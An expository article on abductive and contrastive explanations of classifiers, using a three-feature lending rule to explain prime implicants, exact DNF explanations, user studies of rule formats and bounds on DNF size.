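# Abductive explanations for black-box classifiers: when a short rule or DNF exactly matches a model's behaviour

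## What is an abductive explanation?

An abductive explanation of a classifier's decision is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank's software turns down an applicant who has a stable income, high debts and no guarantor. If the high debts and the missing guarantor together guarantee a refusal at any income, but neither does alone, those two facts form an abductive explanation of the refusal. The concept belongs to formal explainability, a branch of research on provably correct explanations of machine-learning models. Researchers in this field usually shorten the name to AXp.

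The definition of an abductive explanation treats a classifier as a function. In Marques-Silva's (2022) survey, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, each of $m$ features takes its values from a domain $D_i$, and the feature space $F = D_1 \times \dots \times D_m$ contains every possible combination of values. The classifier is a function $\kappa$ that assigns each point of $F$ one class from a finite set. The same function has the same explanations whether a decision tree, a neural network or a page of if-statements implements it, but the implementation affects who can find them. A black box is a classifier that people can query for outputs but whose internals they cannot see or choose not to use.

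### A loan decision with three features

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a small Boolean function as its running example, which can be read as a lending rule. Let $x_1 = 1$ mean that the applicant has a stable income, $x_2 = 1$ that the applicant has low debt, and $x_3 = 1$ that the applicant has a guarantor. These three features give eight possible kinds of applicant. The classifier returns 1 (grant the loan) if the applicant has both a stable income and low debt, or has a guarantor, that is, if $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ holds. Otherwise it returns 0 (refuse).

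| Stable income ($x_1$) | Low debt ($x_2$) | Guarantor ($x_3$) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (grant) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (grant) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (grant) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (grant) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (grant) |

In logic, a literal is a test on one feature, such as $x_3 = 1$ or $x_2 = 0$; with yes/no features, logicians write these as $x_3$ and $\neg x_2$. A term is an "and" of literals. A formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, is an "or" of terms, and a $k$-DNF is a DNF whose terms each have at most $k$ literals. The lending rule is a 2-DNF with terms $x_1 \wedge x_2$ and $x_3$.

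A term is an implicant of a class if every input that satisfies the term gets that class. An implicant is prime if removing any literal makes it no longer an implicant. The term $x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge \neg x_3$ is an implicant of "grant", since the one row it picks out is a granted loan, but it is not prime, because it remains an implicant without $\neg x_3$. The prime implicants of "grant" are $x_1 \wedge x_2$ and $x_3$, and those of "refuse" are $\neg x_1 \wedge \neg x_3$ and $\neg x_2 \wedge \neg x_3$.

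### Weak AXps and AXps

Take an input $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ to which the classifier assigns class $c$. A set of features $X$ is a weak AXp for that decision if fixing those features at their values in $\mathbf{v}$ guarantees class $c$:

$$\text{WeakAXp}(X): \quad \forall \mathbf{x} \in F.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

An AXp is a weak AXp with nothing to spare, meaning that no proper subset of it is a weak AXp:

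$$\text{AXp}(X): \quad \text{WeakAXp}(X) \wedge \forall X' \subsetneq X.\ \neg\text{WeakAXp}(X')$$

The classifier refuses the applicant $(1,0,0)$. The debt alone, $\{x_2\}$, does not guarantee a refusal, because $(1,0,1)$ has the same debt and gets the loan. The missing guarantor alone, $\{x_3\}$, fails on $(1,1,0)$. Fixing both features leaves only two rows of the table, $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$, and both are refusals. So $\{x_2, x_3\}$ is a weak AXp, and since neither feature suffices by itself, it is an AXp. It is the only one, because $\{x_1, x_2\}$ fails on $(1,0,1)$, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ fails on $(1,1,0)$, and the full set of three features passes but is not minimal.

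A bank clerk might have told this applicant, "We refused you because of your debts." But that explanation also fits applicant $(1,0,1)$, whose loan was approved. The AXp condition rules out explanations that fit both a declined and an approved application. Marques-Silva mentions this fault when criticising explanation methods without guarantees.

The applicant $(1,1,1)$ gets the loan and has two AXps, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ (the sound finances) and $\{x_3\}$ (the guarantor). Either is enough for approval. An AXp is subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature would leave the set insufficient. It need not have the fewest features of all sufficient sets, and finding one that does is in general harder than finding any AXp.

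Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that every decision has at least one AXp. One can be reached by starting from the full set of features, which guarantees the decision, and deleting features until removing any other would lose that guarantee. If a classifier gives every input the same class, this process ends with the empty set. Adding features to a weak AXp always gives another weak AXp, so checking minimality only requires trying to remove each feature on its own. The algorithms that compute AXps for readable models rely on this.

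The length of an AXp depends on the classifier. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) studies a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes. The decision for one Republican had 30 AXps, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. Across all its decisions, the classifier had 506 distinct AXps, each containing between 9 and 13 votes. An AXp can also be much shorter than the reason one would read off the model. Marques-Silva gives a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which one input follows a path that tests all five features, although its only AXp contains just two of them.

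The guarantee covers every point of the feature space, including combinations that never occur in practice, which can make an AXp longer than necessary. Suppose guarantors only back people with low debt, so that no applicant has $x_3 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Among the applicants who can exist, high debt alone is then enough to guarantee the refusal of $(1,0,0)$. The standard definition does not restrict which inputs are possible, so some researchers add constraints that do.

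### Contrastive explanations and the link between the two

Someone who has just been refused a loan may care less about what sufficed for the refusal than about what would have changed it. A contrastive explanation, or CXp, answers that second question. A set of features $Y$ is a weak CXp if changing features in $Y$, and no others, can produce a different class:

$$\text{WeakCXp}(Y): \quad \exists \mathbf{x} \in F.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c$$

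A CXp is a subset-minimal weak CXp. The refused applicant $(1,0,0)$ has two, $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$. The applicant would get the loan with lower debt alone, $(1,1,0)$, or with a guarantor alone, $(1,0,1)$. Income is in neither CXp because losing the stable income would only lead to another refusal.

The formula requires only that at least one change to the features in the CXp alters the class. With yes/no features this hardly matters, because each feature has only one other value. If debt were measured in euros, though, $\{\text{debt}\}$ could be a CXp because reducing debt by 10,000 changes the class, even if reducing it by 1,000 does not. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva therefore propose a stricter notion, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which specifies the new values, and any old values that must stay, so that the class is certain to change.

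The set of all AXps for a decision and the set of all its CXps determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with every member of the collection. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the AXps of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa.

A set $X$ guarantees the decision if and only if no change to the features outside $X$ can alter it. This means that no CXp lies wholly outside $X$, so $X$ hits every CXp. The AXps are therefore the minimal sets that hit every CXp, and by similar reasoning the CXps are the minimal sets that hit every AXp. For $(1,0,0)$, the only minimal set that hits both $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ is $\{x_2, x_3\}$, the AXp from before. For $(1,1,1)$, the AXps are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$, so the CXps must be $\{x_1,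 x_3\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. The table confirms that this applicant would have to lose the guarantor and also either the stable income or the low debt before the bank refused.

The published proof instead uses Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. The input's feature values contradict the claim that the classifier does *not* return $c$. The AXps are the minimal sets of feature values that still contradict this claim, and the CXps are the minimal sets whose removal eliminates the contradiction. The theorem let researchers explain classifiers using well-developed methods for analysing contradictory sets of formulas, including methods for listing all the AXps of a decision instead of finding just one. It also implies that a feature appears in some AXp if and only if it appears in some CXp.

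### Why "abductive"

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "abduction" for a kind of inference distinct from deduction and induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his schema: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be expected; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Peirce saw this as a way to arrive at hypotheses, which scientists would then test.

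Philosophers today mostly use "abduction" differently, to mean inference to the best explanation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), you know that Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, and then hear that they have been out jogging together. You conclude that they have made up. This conclusion may be wrong, and you would have less reason to believe it if you learned that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss.

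Computer scientists formalized Peirce's pattern as logic-based abduction. It starts from a background theory, a set of hypotheses that may be assumed, and an observation to explain (the "manifestation"). An explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, logically entails the observation. *Representative Sets in Propositional Abduction* (2026) gives an example. The theory states that $a$ and $b$ together imply $m$, that $a$ and $c$ imply $m$, that $a$ and $d$ imply $m$, and that $b$ and $c$ cannot both be true. If the observation is $m$, the minimal explanations are $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{a,d\}$. The set $\{a,b,c\}$ would also entail $m$, but it is not an explanation because it contradicts the theory.

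In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) use the trained classifier as the theory and the input's feature values as the hypotheses. They write the classifier as a set of logical or arithmetical constraints, and they did this for neural networks.

| Logic-based abduction | Explaining a decision | The refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
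| Background theory | The classifier, written as constraints | Grant exactly when $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ |
| Hypotheses | The input's feature values | $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, $x_3 = 0$ |
| Observation | The decision | Refuse |
| Minimal explanation | AXp | $x_2 = 0$, $x_3 = 0$ |

The consistency condition holds automatically here. The applicant exists and the classifier did refuse, so the feature values cannot contradict the theory. The remaining condition, entailment, is the weak AXp condition in other notation.

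The decision follows deductively from an AXp, so no further fact about the applicant can undo it, whereas a reconciliation is only the most plausible explanation of the jogging. The bank doesn't have to guess at the hypotheses, because it already knows the applicant's income and debts. $(1,1,1)$ has two AXps, and the definition doesn't rank them by plausibility or give any other reason to prefer one. The search for an AXp shares only its direction with Peirce's idea, since it also goes from an outcome back to assumptions that would make it a matter of course. The certainty is about the classifier, so the fact that $\{x_2, x_3\}$ guarantees a refusal is not evidence that such applicants fail to repay.

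### Names and history

Pierre Marquis had connected abduction with prime implicants by 1991, long before anyone applied the idea to machine learning. According to Marques-Silva, two research teams independently started the recent work. Shih and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, converted Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams that provably give the same outputs, and read explanations off the diagrams. They called the explanations PI-explanations, for "prime implicant". The other team, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, wanted a method for any model that can be written as constraints, and named their explanations after abduction.

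Darwiche and Hirth then renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons", to match the other kinds of reason they were defining. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues settled on "abductive explanation" because they needed a term to pair with "contrastive explanation". Darwiche and Ji (2022) confirm in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* that the three names mean the same thing.

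The term "necessary reason" has been used in two senses. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) used it for a decision's only sufficient reason, but in Darwiche and Ji (2022) it corresponds to a CXp. The refusal of $(1,0,0)$ has one necessary reason in the 2020 sense, $\{x_2, x_3\}$, and two in the 2022 sense, $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$.

### One decision or the whole classifier

The AXps and CXps described so far are local explanations because each concerns a single input. The same idea gives a global explanation when only the class is fixed. Marques-Silva defines a global AXp for class $c$ as any prime implicant of "$\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$". The loan classifier has four: $x_1 \wedge x_2$ and $x_3$ for granting, and $\neg x_1 \wedge \neg x_3$ and $\neg x_2 \wedge \neg x_3$ for refusing. For yes/no features and two classes, the AXps of an input are the global AXps that the input satisfies, so every AXp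 of the eight inputs in the table is one of these four terms.

Joining the two granting terms with "or" gives $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$, a DNF that matches the classifier exactly. Joining only the AXps of one decision generally gives a DNF that covers only some of the inputs with that decision. Darwiche and Hirth call this disjunction the complete reason for the decision. For $(1,1,0)$ it is $x_1 \wedge x_2$, which leaves out everyone who gets a loan only through a guarantor. For $(1,1,1)$ it equals the whole granting rule.

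### Exact match and fidelity

A rule matches a classifier exactly if the two agree on every input in the feature space. Fidelity, a weaker and more common measure, is the share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution on which they agree. Researchers often report fidelity for a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier and shown in its place.

Suppose we use "grant the loan if and only if there is a guarantor" as a surrogate for the lending rule. The surrogate disagrees with the lending rule on one row, $(1,1,0)$. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, its fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5%. If that one kind makes up 1% of applicants, fidelity is 99%, and if it makes up 40%, fidelity is 60%. Only the distribution of applicants changes between these cases. An exact match holds under every distribution, but a fidelity of 100% implies an exact match only if every input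 has nonzero probability.

A single "if" rule can also be measured by its precision, the share of matching inputs that get the stated class, and its coverage, the share of all inputs that match. "If there is a guarantor, grant" has a precision of 100% and, if all rows are equally common, a coverage of 50%. Any AXp read as a rule has 100% precision by definition, but the definition sets no minimum coverage. For example, an AXp that fixes nine of the 16 congressional votes covers one in 512 of the possible voting records.

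Faithfulness is the broader property that an explanation's claims are true of the model. The guarantor rule is faithful as a sufficient condition for a loan, but not as a description of the bank's whole policy. Anyone can check this for the loan classifier by querying all eight possible inputs. The voting classifier has 65,536 possible inputs, and a model with 30 yes/no features has more than a billion. People who can only query a model that large have to test the AXp condition on a sample of inputs, and the resulting sample-based AXp may fail on an input they didn't try.

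## Why is a DNF that reproduces every decision wanted as an explanation?

An AXp gives the reason for one decision. That is enough for a customer asking about a single loan, but a regulator who wants to know a bank's lending policy needs one statement that covers every decision. A DNF built from AXps can serve both, and this is the main argument for treating it as the ideal explanation of a classifier.

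### From single reasons to one formula

Take a classifier with two classes and call class 1 the positive one. Every input has at least one AXp, so we can pick an AXp $X_{\mathbf{v}}$ for each positive input $\mathbf{v}$ and write it as a term, the "and" of its feature values. Because an AXp guarantees the decision with no feature to spare, this term is a prime implicant of class 1. Joining the terms of all positive inputs with "or" gives

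$$B(\mathbf{x}) = \bigvee_{\mathbf{v}:\ \kappa(\mathbf{v})=1}\ \bigwedge_{i \in X_{\mathbf{v}}} (x_i = v_i)$$

Each positive input satisfies its own term, so $B$ is true on it. Every term guarantees class 1, so no negative input satisfies any of them. $B$ is therefore true on exactly the inputs that the classifier puts in class 1. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) uses this step to link short AXps to $k$-DNFs.

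A DNF with one AXp for each positive input is enough to match the classifier exactly. If we include all the AXps of every positive input, the formula contains every prime implicant of the class, since a prime implicant is an AXp of any input that satisfies it. This longer formula is called the Blake canonical form, after Archie Blake, who presented it in 1932. It is unique apart from the order of its terms, so two auditors who compute it for the same classifier get the same formula.

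The Blake canonical form is not always the shortest DNF. Suppose a bank lends to homeowners who have a job and to jobless people who have a guarantor. Homeowners with a guarantor then get a loan whether they have a job or not, so "homeowner and guarantor" is also a prime implicant. The other two terms already cover these people. Dropping the extra term keeps the match exact but omits a valid reason, and DNF minimisation is the problem of choosing which terms to drop. In the three-feature lending rule, $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$, both terms are needed.

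The construction also works for features with more than two values, but the formula can be long because an AXp fixes exact values. If a bank lends to everyone with an income of at least 30,000 euros, and records income in whole thousands from 0 to 200, the formula needs 171 terms, from "income = 30" to "income = 200". If "income at least 30" is allowed as a literal, the formula needs only one term.

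### What a reader can do with the formula

Someone with a short DNF can work out the classifier's decision by hand. Zachary Lipton named this property simulatability in 2016, meaning that a person can take an input and step through the whole model in reasonable time. With a DNF, the reader looks for a term that the input satisfies. If there is one, the decision is positive and the term is a sufficient reason for it; otherwise the decision is negative. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) mentions this ease of scanning as an advantage of rule sets. If having a guarantor is a term by itself in a loan classifier's DNF, the reader can stop after checking that one literal for an applicant who has one.

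A reviewer can also compare each term with a policy or a law, because each term is a sufficient condition on its own. The term $x_3$ means that the bank lends to anyone with a guarantor, including people with heavy debts and no stable income. If the bank's written policy requires a stable income from everyone, the reviewer has found a breach without testing any applications.

If the terms are prime implicants, they also show which features matter. Suppose a term for granting a loan contains the literal "male". Without that literal, the remaining conditions don't guarantee a loan, so there is a possible applicant who meets them and whom the bank refuses. This applicant must be a woman, because the full term guarantees a loan to every man who meets the conditions. If we change only her sex, the bank grants the loan. If no term mentions sex, changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision.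 When the terms are not prime, a DNF can mention a feature that doesn't affect the decision. For example, "male with a guarantor, or female with a guarantor" mentions sex, but the decision does not depend on it.

An exact DNF also lists every way to get a loan, including rare ones that even a large collection of explained decisions may miss. This matters to an auditor looking for a loophole and to an applicant who wants to know all the ways to qualify.

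### The shortest equivalent formula

An exact formula can still be too long to read, so *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) defines a general explanation of a classifier as an equivalent formula of minimal size. The size of a Boolean formula is the number of times variables, "and", "or" and "not" occur in it. The lending rule has size 5, with three variables and two connectives.

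Kuusisto and Janhunen (2023), in *Explaining with Short Boolean Formulas in Practice*, give an example of how much such an explanation can remove. Their classifier is

$$(p_1 \rightarrow p_2) \rightarrow \big((p_2 \rightarrow (p_3 \rightarrow p_4)) \rightarrow ((p_1 \wedge p_3) \rightarrow p_4)\big)$$

It seems to depend on four features, but it is true for every input. The shortest equivalent formula is simply "true".

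A general explanation need not be a DNF. The formula $\neg((x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3)$ describes the lending rule's refusals and has size 6, while the DNF for the same refusals has size 11. The longer DNF is useful because each of its terms is a reason the bank can give a customer. A reader of the shorter formula has to work those reasons out.

For single decisions, Jaakkola and colleagues define a special explanation as a shortest formula that holds for the input and guarantees the decision. They prove that at least one such formula is always an "and" of some of the input's literals. A special explanation of a positive decision is therefore close to an AXp, but it must be as short as possible, while an AXp only needs to have no spare literals. DNFs are attractive because they include these local reasons in a global description.

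### Trees, rule lists and importance scores

A decision tree also gives both a global description and a reason for each decision. Cooper and colleagues point out that the paths to the positive leaves form a DNF for the positive class and the paths to the negative leaves form one for the negative class. No term is longer than the tree's depth. A tree for the lending rule could test for a guarantor, then for a stable income, then for low debt. Its path to a loan without a guarantor is "no guarantor, stable income, low debt", although stable income and low debt are enough by themselves. The path includes "no guarantor" because each input must follow exactly one path. Terms in a DNF may overlap, so they can omit such conditions.

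A rule list, or decision list, is a sequence of "if, else if" rules in which the first matching rule decides. It can be compact, but a later rule applies only when no earlier rule matches, so it can't be understood on its own. Lists can also contain redundant conditions. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives a list for the function $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)$ in which a rule with four literals decides the input $(1,0,1,1)$, though $x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = 1$ suffice.

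Feature-importance scores assign a number to each feature. One simple score is the probability that changing a feature flips the decision for a random input. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the lending rule gives the guarantor a score of 0.75 and gives income and debt 0.25 each. The scores are the same for a different bank that requires a guarantor and also either a stable income or low debt, $x_3 \wedge (x_1 \vee x_2)$, even though a guarantor is sufficient for a loan at the first bank and necessary but not sufficient at the second. The scores show how much each feature matters but not how the features combine, which a customer or auditor needs to know to predict a decision. However, there is only one score per feature, however complicated the classifier is, while a DNF can grow far longer than anyone will read.

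### Reasons for the other class

A DNF for loans provides reasons for granting them. To get reasons for refusals, we have to negate it and rewrite the result as another DNF:

$$\neg\big((x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3\big) \;=\; (\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2) \wedge \neg x_3 \;=\; (\neg x_1 \wedge \neg x_3) \vee (\neg x_2 \wedge \neg x_3)$$

The guarantor alone can justify a loan, but justifying a refusal takes more than one fact, because the reason must include a failed condition from every term that grants a loan.

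With three features the difference is small, but it grows with the number of routes. A bank might have ten routes to a loan, each requiring two conditions that appear in no other route. The DNF for granting then has ten terms. Every reason for refusal must include at least ten failed conditions, one from each route. Each route can fail in two ways, so the DNF for refusals has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ terms.

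A short formula that Kuusisto and Janhunen fitted to 1,000 real credit records with 68 yes/no attributes has the same imbalance. It gives a positive decision for "not (negative balance and above-median loan duration), or employment at managerial level". As a DNF, this has three terms of one literal each: no negative balance, a loan duration that isn't above the median, or a managerial job. The only reason for refusal is the combination of a negative balance, an above-median loan duration and no managerial job. The formula had an error of 27% on the data, against 24% for a neural network, so it is an example of a readable rule and not an exact description of a black box.

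The class that needs explaining is often the negative one. Jaakkola and colleagues (2022) observe that explanations of automated insurance decisions typically matter only when the insurer rejects an application. A bank that publishes only its DNF for granting loans gives short reasons mainly to approved applicants. This is why Cooper and colleagues call a classifier interpretable only if both classes have DNFs with short terms. The bank could instead publish only the DNF for refusals, but then the terms for granting loans might be long.

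### How well people understand rules

The case for DNFs depends on people being able to use them. An experiment with 47 students on a data-mining course at Stanford University tested something close to this. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list, learned by an algorithm from the records of about 150,000 patients. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, and the rules for any one class, joined with "or", form a DNF.

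In ten of the twelve questions, students had to say whether certain facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a diagnosis, for example whether a patient who smoked and had a respiratory illness must have lung cancer. This is the weak AXp condition in everyday language. In the other two, students had to describe in writing all the patients with a given disease.

| Task and measure | Decision set | Decision list |
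|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency questions: correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| Sufficiency questions: average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Written descriptions: correct | 81% | 17% |
| Written descriptions: average time, correct answers only | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Written descriptions: average length, correct answers only | 31 words | 121 words |

Students who read the list often forgot that a rule applies only when no earlier rule does. Readers of both the list and the unordered set sometimes described one rule for a disease and overlooked the others, missing part of the "or".

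The format isn't the only possible cause of the large gap in the written descriptions. Different algorithms produced the set and the list, so they were different models rather than one model in two layouts. Rules in the set averaged about three conditions, while rules in the list averaged more than eight, counting those a reader must carry over from earlier rules. The students already knew how "and", "or" and "if-then-else" work, so a typical loan applicant might do worse.

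Other experiments have favoured formats other than unordered rules. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, found that inexperienced users answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables than with trees or rules. In *Interpreting Predictive Models*, people reasoned better with decision trees extracted from a black box than with rule lists. This second result is weak evidence about DNFs, which avoid the ordering that makes lists hard to read.

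How hard rules are to use depends on more than their length. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage et al., 2019) varied the number of lines in decision sets, how often variables recurred, and whether the rules introduced new concepts that the reader had to keep in mind. New concepts hurt performance more than repeated variables did. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), a preregistered experiment with 338 people from the US and the UK, found that visual design strongly affected how efficiently people read rules but had little effect on their accuracy. Two DNFs with the same number of literals may therefore take quite different amounts of work to use.

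*RuleMatrix* (2018) comes closer to the black-box setting. Nine participants used an interactive display of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, extracted from a neural network that predicted diabetes. They took almost 15 minutes on average to finish 12 tasks, and one had trouble understanding that all the conditions of a rule must hold together. With so few participants, the experiment shows that such a display is usable, but not how it compares with others.

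Explaining decisions one at a time may not be enough to make a model predictable. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa et al., 2021) found that rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor that had decided a system's advice but did not help them learn to predict its behaviour. This gives some support to showing people the whole formula, though the experiment did not test this. None of these studies gave people a DNF that exactly matched a black box, so the evidence that the format helps readers is indirect.

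### If the rule matches, why keep the model?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary, because people could use a short rule that gives the same output on every input instead. A rule that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a person facing a particular decision may not know whether the rule is right about it. Rudin recommends training a readable model from the beginning.

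Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of the forms will contain an error. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules that predicts re-arrest equally well using only age and the number of past crimes. These rules could replace COMPAS, but they don't explain its decisions, because two equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same defendant.

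Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2024) supports Rudin's view. On seven datasets, its very short formulas were about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. However, computing the formulas took days on powerful machines in the worst case. Rudin's advice seems sound for an organisation that is still choosing a model for such data.

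But many people who want an explanation cannot replace the model because they do not own it, as with defendants and journalists examining COMPAS. For these outsiders, the perfect explanation that Rudin considers superfluous would be the most useful kind. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, it fitted a linear model that used race and concluded that the program was biased. Rudin objects that this did not show that COMPAS itself used race, since race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. An exact DNF made of prime implicants would have shown whether race, as an input, could change the program's output.

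Replacing a model also doesn't explain the decisions it has already made. A bank that adopts a simple rule today may still have to justify last year's refusals, and the new rule explains them only if it agrees with the old model on those cases. If the rule matches the model exactly, the bank can also switch to it knowing that no decision will change.

Finally, nobody can tell from a neural network's weights alone whether a three-term DNF computes the same function, so someone has to search for one. Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) note that their method, designed for learning from data, could also explain a black box if the black box first labelled the data. If a search finds a short formula and a proof confirms the match, the owner can follow Rudin's advice and retire the model. Rudin's objection then concerns what to do with the rule and is no reason not to search for it.

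Marques-Silva criticises the call for readable models on different grounds, arguing that decision trees, lists and sets can give reasons with arbitrarily many redundant conditions, so they need formal explanations too. A bank that replaces its model with a DNF of prime implicants avoids this problem when it grants a loan, because every term is already an AXp, but it still has to find the reason when it refuses one.

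## When does a short exact DNF exist?

Every classifier with yes/no features has an exact DNF, because we can write each input in class 1 as a term. With $n$ features, $2^{n-1}$ terms are always enough. The inputs form $2^{n-1}$ pairs that differ only in the first feature, and each pair needs at most one term. That term leaves out the first feature if both inputs are in class 1 and includes it if only one is. For 30 features, this limit is more than 500 million terms. Whether a much shorter DNF exists depends on how short the reasons for single decisions are.

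### Short reasons and short formulas

Cooper and colleagues call a classifier $k$-AXp-interpretable if every decision has an AXp with at most $k$ features. They prove that a classifier with yes/no features has this property if and only if both it and its complement (the same classifier with the two classes swapped) are $k$-DNFs.

If every decision has such an AXp, joining the AXps for each class with "or" gives a $k$-DNF for that class. Conversely, if both $k$-DNFs exist, every input satisfies a term in one of them. That term has at most $k$ literals and guarantees the decision, so it contains an AXp with at most $k$ features.

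The lending rule is 2-AXp-interpretable because no term for granting or refusing has more than two literals. The rule for the earlier bank with ten separate routes to a loan is not, because its reasons for refusal have ten literals, so its smallest $k$ is 10. Complexity theorists call this smallest $k$ the certificate complexity of the function.

Short AXps for all decisions also guarantee short CXps. If an approved applicant's loan has an AXp of at most $k$ features, copying the values of those features to any refused applicant forces the bank to grant the loan, so the refusal has a CXp within those features. Short CXps do not guarantee short AXps, as the parity function below shows.

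The main theorem limits the number of terms. A $k$-AXp-interpretable classifier has a $k$-DNF with at most $k^k$ terms, however many features there are.

| Longest reason ($k$) | Most terms for one class ($k^k$) | Most reasons for both classes ($2k^k$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 6,250 |

The proof works by counting how often terms share literals. Let $N$ be the number of prime implicants of "grant" with at most $k$ literals. A granting term and a refusing term must contradict each other on some feature, because otherwise an applicant could satisfy both.

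1. Pick any refusing term with at most $k$ literals. Each of the $N$ granting terms contradicts at least one of these literals, so some literal $\ell_1$ appears in at least $N/k$ granting terms.
2. If $\ell_1$ alone does not guarantee a loan, the bank refuses some applicant who satisfies it. A refusing term that covers this applicant cannot contradict $\ell_1$. The granting terms with $\ell_1$ must therefore contradict it on another literal, and at least $N/k^2$ of them share a second literal $\ell_2$.
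3. After $k$ such rounds, at least $N/k^k$ granting terms contain the same $k$ literals. Since no term is longer than $k$, only one term can do so, and $N$ is at most $k^k$.

If the shared literals already guarantee a loan after fewer rounds, only one prime implicant can contain them, which gives an even lower limit.

Some classifiers reach the limit. If the bank with separate routes had three routes of three conditions each, the DNF for granting would need three terms, and the DNF for refusing would need all $3^3 = 27$ of its terms.

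For $k = 2$ there is a complete list. Every 2-AXp-interpretable classifier has one of these forms, where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are literals that need not be different:

- $(a \wedge b) \vee (c \wedge d)$
- $(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) \vee (c \wedge d)$
- $(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) \vee (c \wedge d) \vee (d \wedge a)$

The lending rule has the first form, with the guarantor as both $c$ and $d$. Even a classifier with a million input features uses at most four of them if each of its decisions can be explained by two features.

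The theorem also implies that a family of models has a fixed limit on the length of its reasons if and only if it has a fixed limit on the total length of its DNFs. The second limit can be much larger. With reasons of five features, a customer gets a readable explanation of any decision, but an auditor may have to read a DNF with 3,125 terms.

### Functions with no short DNF

The parity function is simple to define but has no short DNF. It returns 1 if an even number of its features equal 1. Changing any one feature changes the class, so every decision has single-feature CXps. But a term that leaves out a feature covers inputs of both classes, so every term must fix all $n$ features. The DNF therefore has $2^{n-1}$ terms, or 512 for ten features. The pairing argument gives $2^{n-1}$ as the upper limit, so no function needs more terms than parity.

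The majority function returns 1 if more than half of its features equal 1. With nine features, any five that equal 1 guarantee class 1, and no four do. The DNF has one term for each choice of five features, which gives $\binom{9}{5} = 126$ terms of five literals. None of these terms can be removed, because an input with exactly five ones satisfies only one term. With 21 features, the DNF has 352,716 terms of 11 literals.

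Majority needs far fewer terms if the DNF may be wrong on a small constant share of inputs. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (Yang and Tan, 2020) gives an approximation with $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ terms, so the exponent grows with the square root of the number of features. Parity benefits far less. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the paper's approximation has $2^{(1-2\varepsilon)n}$ terms, which is still about 17 million for 30 features and an error of 10%.

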